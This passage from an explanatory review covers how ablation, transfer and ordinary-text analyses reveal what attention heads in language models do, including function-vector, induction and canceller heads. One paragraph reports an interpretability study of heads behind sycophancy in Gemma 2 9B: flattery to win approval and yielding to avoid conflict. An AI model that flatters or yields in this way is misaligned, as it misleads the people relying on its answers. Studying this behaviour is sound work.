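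Quirke also trained a small transformer to add and subtract, using three random seeds. In one seed, injecting a vector into the residual stream did make the model give the other operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with at most 33% for a random vector of the same size. The other two seeds never formed a strong, compact signal of this kind, so Quirke could not test the method on them. The successful injection was also into the residual stream of a tiny model, not a single head in a large one.

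The study has several other limits, which Quirke sets out:

- The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family.
- The questions followed fixed templates, and most of the earlier head transfers have no confidence intervals.
- Quirke did not test whether MLPs or larger combinations of heads carry a transferable operation.
- None of the models was larger than eight billion parameters or specialised for reasoning.

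The results therefore show that passing the first three tests does not guarantee passing the fourth. These models may still have a transferable instruction to add or subtract, and a head might compute a step that works only alongside other information in its own prompt.

### Heads that carry a task from one prompt to another

Some heads, called function-vector heads, do pass a transfer test. They take part in few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. For example, after "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it should continue with "slow". The outputs of these heads make up a function vector, which represents the task. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

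Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified these heads with a method that Todd and colleagues had introduced. They averaged each head's output over prompts for a task, then shuffled the answers in other prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer $y$ when its average output replaces its output in the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$:

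$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = P\big(y \mid \tilde{p};\; r^h \to \bar{r}^h\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde{p}\big)$$

They built a function vector by adding together the average outputs of the 2% of heads with the highest scores. Adding this vector to shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in most of their models. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up (2026)* instead uses a separate vector for each prompt, formed from the heads' outputs at that prompt's last token.

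Yin and Steinhardt mainly asked whether few-shot learning depends more on function-vector heads or on induction heads. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2. They chose function-vector heads using 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt. Each ablation replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with averages.

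Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap little. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. This could have been because some of the removed induction heads also carried function vectors.

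They therefore repeated the ablations, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did little more damage than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, and the gap tended to widen with model size.

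The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because their selection score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention to repeated random tokens. Selecting and testing heads on separate tasks avoids reusing examples, but it does not remove this difference. Ranking induction heads by their causal effect might have identified a different set.

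The effect of removing a head also depends on which skill is tested. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In the larger models, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The older and newer results can therefore both be right, because predicting later tokens and learning a task from examples are different skills.

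In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same division in three models based on a three-billion-parameter design. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning, and induction heads mattered more for the gain from context. The models were a standard transformer, one that started shallow and gained copies of its own layers during training, and one that applied the same block of layers twice.

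The looped model's strongest heads ended training with induction scores close to those of the standard model. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of heads, removing induction heads hurt the looped model more than the standard model on both measures. Heads with similar attention patterns can therefore differ in importance because the rest of the model differs.

Transferring a function vector shows that it can supply the task, but other heads still have to use it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit (2026)* separated these steps in Gemma 2 2B, using patterns in which the last of three items repeats the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The researchers took function vectors from prompts with ten examples, added them at 25 times their strength to prompts with no examples, and then zeroed two groups of heads.

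| Condition | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, seven rule-inferring heads zeroed | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, nine read-out heads zeroed | 13% | 29% |

Random vectors of the same size gave only 0.5% accuracy, so the size of the change did not cause the improvement. On ABB, the function vector fully replaced the output of the rule-inferring heads. The read-out heads remained necessary because they use the rule to produce an answer. An ordinary ablation could show that both groups matter, but supplying the rule from outside shows that their roles differ.

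### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads became prominent at around step 16,000. Many of the final function-vector heads had strong induction patterns early on, which faded as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

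Two explanations have been proposed. These heads may first learn to copy by induction, as a step toward a more general mechanism that later replaces copying. Or they may keep using induction alongside another mechanism, which would lower their induction scores by making their attention more varied.

Some function-vector heads never had a strong induction pattern, so induction cannot be a necessary stage for every one of them. Function-vector heads with weak induction patterns also still matter for few-shot learning, which counts against the idea that the mechanism depends on combining induction and function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form. Without such an experiment, we can tell from the scores that individual heads change function, but not whether the earlier function made the later one possible.

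### When attention patterns and ablation disagree

*Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B, compared three kinds of agreement: agreement out of warmth, flattery to win approval, and yielding to avoid conflict. It measured the attention and output size of 96 heads in six layers, then removed the heads one at a time. It found mismatches in both directions between these measurements and the effects of removal.

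Only ablation revealed L30H7, which did not stand out on any of the six measures. Two other heads, L30H13 and L30H15, had looked like candidates for conflict avoidance and flattery, but zeroing them had almost no effect on the model's predictions. L26H12's attention changed more than any other head's when the model took on a sycophantic persona, but removing it also made little difference. The study concludes that this change in attention resulted from the model's state and did not cause its answers.

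The evidence that L30H7 is specific to sycophancy is less clear. The claim is based on the effect of zeroing a head divided by the effect of replacing its output with an average. This ratio was between 13 and 23 for L30H7, which the study presents as evidence that the head carries information an average cannot replace. But a high ratio means that the average prevents most of the damage, so the model may need L30H7 mainly for a constant contribution. A more direct comparison found that zeroing L30H7 disrupted warm agreement 2.34 times as much as the other two kinds on average. The effects were also small. Removing ten leading heads together had less than 5% of the effect of removing a whole layer's output.

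*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN (2026)* examined two first-layer heads in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a task involving multiplication, the two heads' attention was equally concentrated, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none. The concentration of a head's attention therefore does not show how much the model's performance depends on that head.

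Ablating a head with the right attention pattern can have little effect on performance because other heads perform the same function. When the attention pattern and the ablation result disagree, the experimenter needs another test to find out why.

### Heads that work against the right answer

Removing a head can also raise the score. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied prompts that labeled pairs of numbers A or B by a hidden rule, such as A whenever the two numbers add up to more than 7. Among heads that responded to the examples' labels, Wang identified "writers", which supported the right label, and "cancellers", which opposed it.

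Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of three Pythia models and two families of rules. The models started only a little above chance, at 55% to 61% with two possible labels, so these heads may behave differently when a model performs a task well.

In Pythia 410M, the writers and the cancellers could hide each other's effects. On one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both groups left it unchanged. An experimenter who removed all these heads together would have concluded that none of them mattered. Mean-ablating both groups lowered the lead by 0.17 nats, so the exact cancellation depended on using zero-ablation.

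A head can help with one skill and hinder another. L11H4 was the strongest canceller in Pythia 410M on both families of rules, but removing it slightly lowered the logit of the right answer on an antonym task. Removing all the cancellers for one rule family lowered that logit by 1.56. "Canceller" therefore describes a head's effect on a particular task, as "carrier" does.

### What heads do in ordinary text

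A head that carries one skill may also do things the experimenter never tested. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining heads across ordinary text and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool shows where a head attends in many passages and estimates which pieces of information produce its attention scores and output.

Earlier research had identified one early head as helping to measure the width of a line of text. At each line break, it attends to the previous one. HeadVis revealed two more behaviours:

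- When a long word consists of several tokens, the head attends from one part to another, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- When a year consists of two tokens, it attends from the last three digits to the 1, as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and covered most of the text in which the head was active. But the examples did not fully show how they worked. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only when the year was between 1000 and 1986, a limit they had not noticed in the examples.

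If an experimenter removed this head and tested only line breaks, arithmetic and general knowledge, the head could look specific to line breaks because no test involved long words or years. The specificity score also depends on which tasks are tested. If the experimenter in the earlier example added a fourth task and performance on it fell by 0.8, the head's score for copying would drop from 0.75 to 0.375, and the result would show that the head matters more for the new task than for copying. A claim that a head carries a skill therefore only compares that skill with the others tested, and the head may also do things that were not tested.

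A head's single function can also be broader than the tested skill. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly contained any. It appeared to find and copy content the model had marked as relevant, whether that was a multiple-choice answer, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one function, but they do not yet have a description precise enough to test across all the text.

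A third head seemed to attend to places that did not belong with the current one. To test this, the researchers wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happened because the query and key matrices gave a country's query a negative match with the keys of its own cities and a nearly neutral match with the keys of foreign cities.

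In ordinary text, the same head sometimes attended to words with no obvious connection to places. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when it reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Looking only at the words would not have revealed the later head's rule or the earlier head that supplied its input.

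These case studies show what the heads respond to and what they write, but not how much the model relies on each behaviour. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders (2024)*, an older study of GPT-2 small, does include an ablation. It broke the outputs of attention layers into simpler features, found only 14 heads whose ten leading features were all closely related, and concluded that about 90% of the model's heads do at least two different things. The researchers built separate test sets for two functions of one such head, L10H2, and removing it did more damage on both than removing any other head in its layer.

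*Successor Heads (2023)* found a similar mix of functions in a successor head, which most often performed succession but also completed acronyms and copied earlier tokens.

One head can keep such functions separate because it writes a vector of many numbers. It can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, so later layers can distinguish them. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

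### Which test supports which claim

The test needed after a drop depends on the claim that the experimenter wants to make.

| Claim | Further test |
|---|---|
| The model needs this head more than comparable ones | Repeat the ablation on fresh examples with matched controls |
| The head matters more for this skill than for similar ones | Measure the drop on each of several closely related skills |
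| The model needs information from the head, not a constant | Replace the head's output with its average |
| The model needs the head while reading the prompt, or while answering | Restore its output at only those positions |
| The head's output can supply the task in another prompt | Transfer it, with controls for shared operations, shared answers and the size of the change |
| A later head uses what this head supplies | Supply the signal directly and remove the later head |
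| The head performs a particular computation | Trace what it reads and writes, then predict its output on new inputs |
| The head does little else | Examine it across ordinary text and ablate it on every function found |

*Characterize Then Distill (2026)* combines several of these tests in a study of decisions based on patients' notes. It tests whether heads are necessary by replacing their outputs with averages, and whether they are sufficient by copying their outputs into the model's run on another patient's note. Because any ranking of 1,600 heads will put some at the top, it also compares the selected heads with random and low-ranked ones, and discounts heads that matter for every decision.

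The tests can give different results without contradicting each other. Qwen's L0H0 failed to transfer addition, but the model still depends on it for time arithmetic. Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small clearly matter for copying, but their effect was not reliably specific to copying. The line-width head's unexpected cutoff at 1986 shows that even the most detailed account of a head's computation may hold only for the inputs tested.
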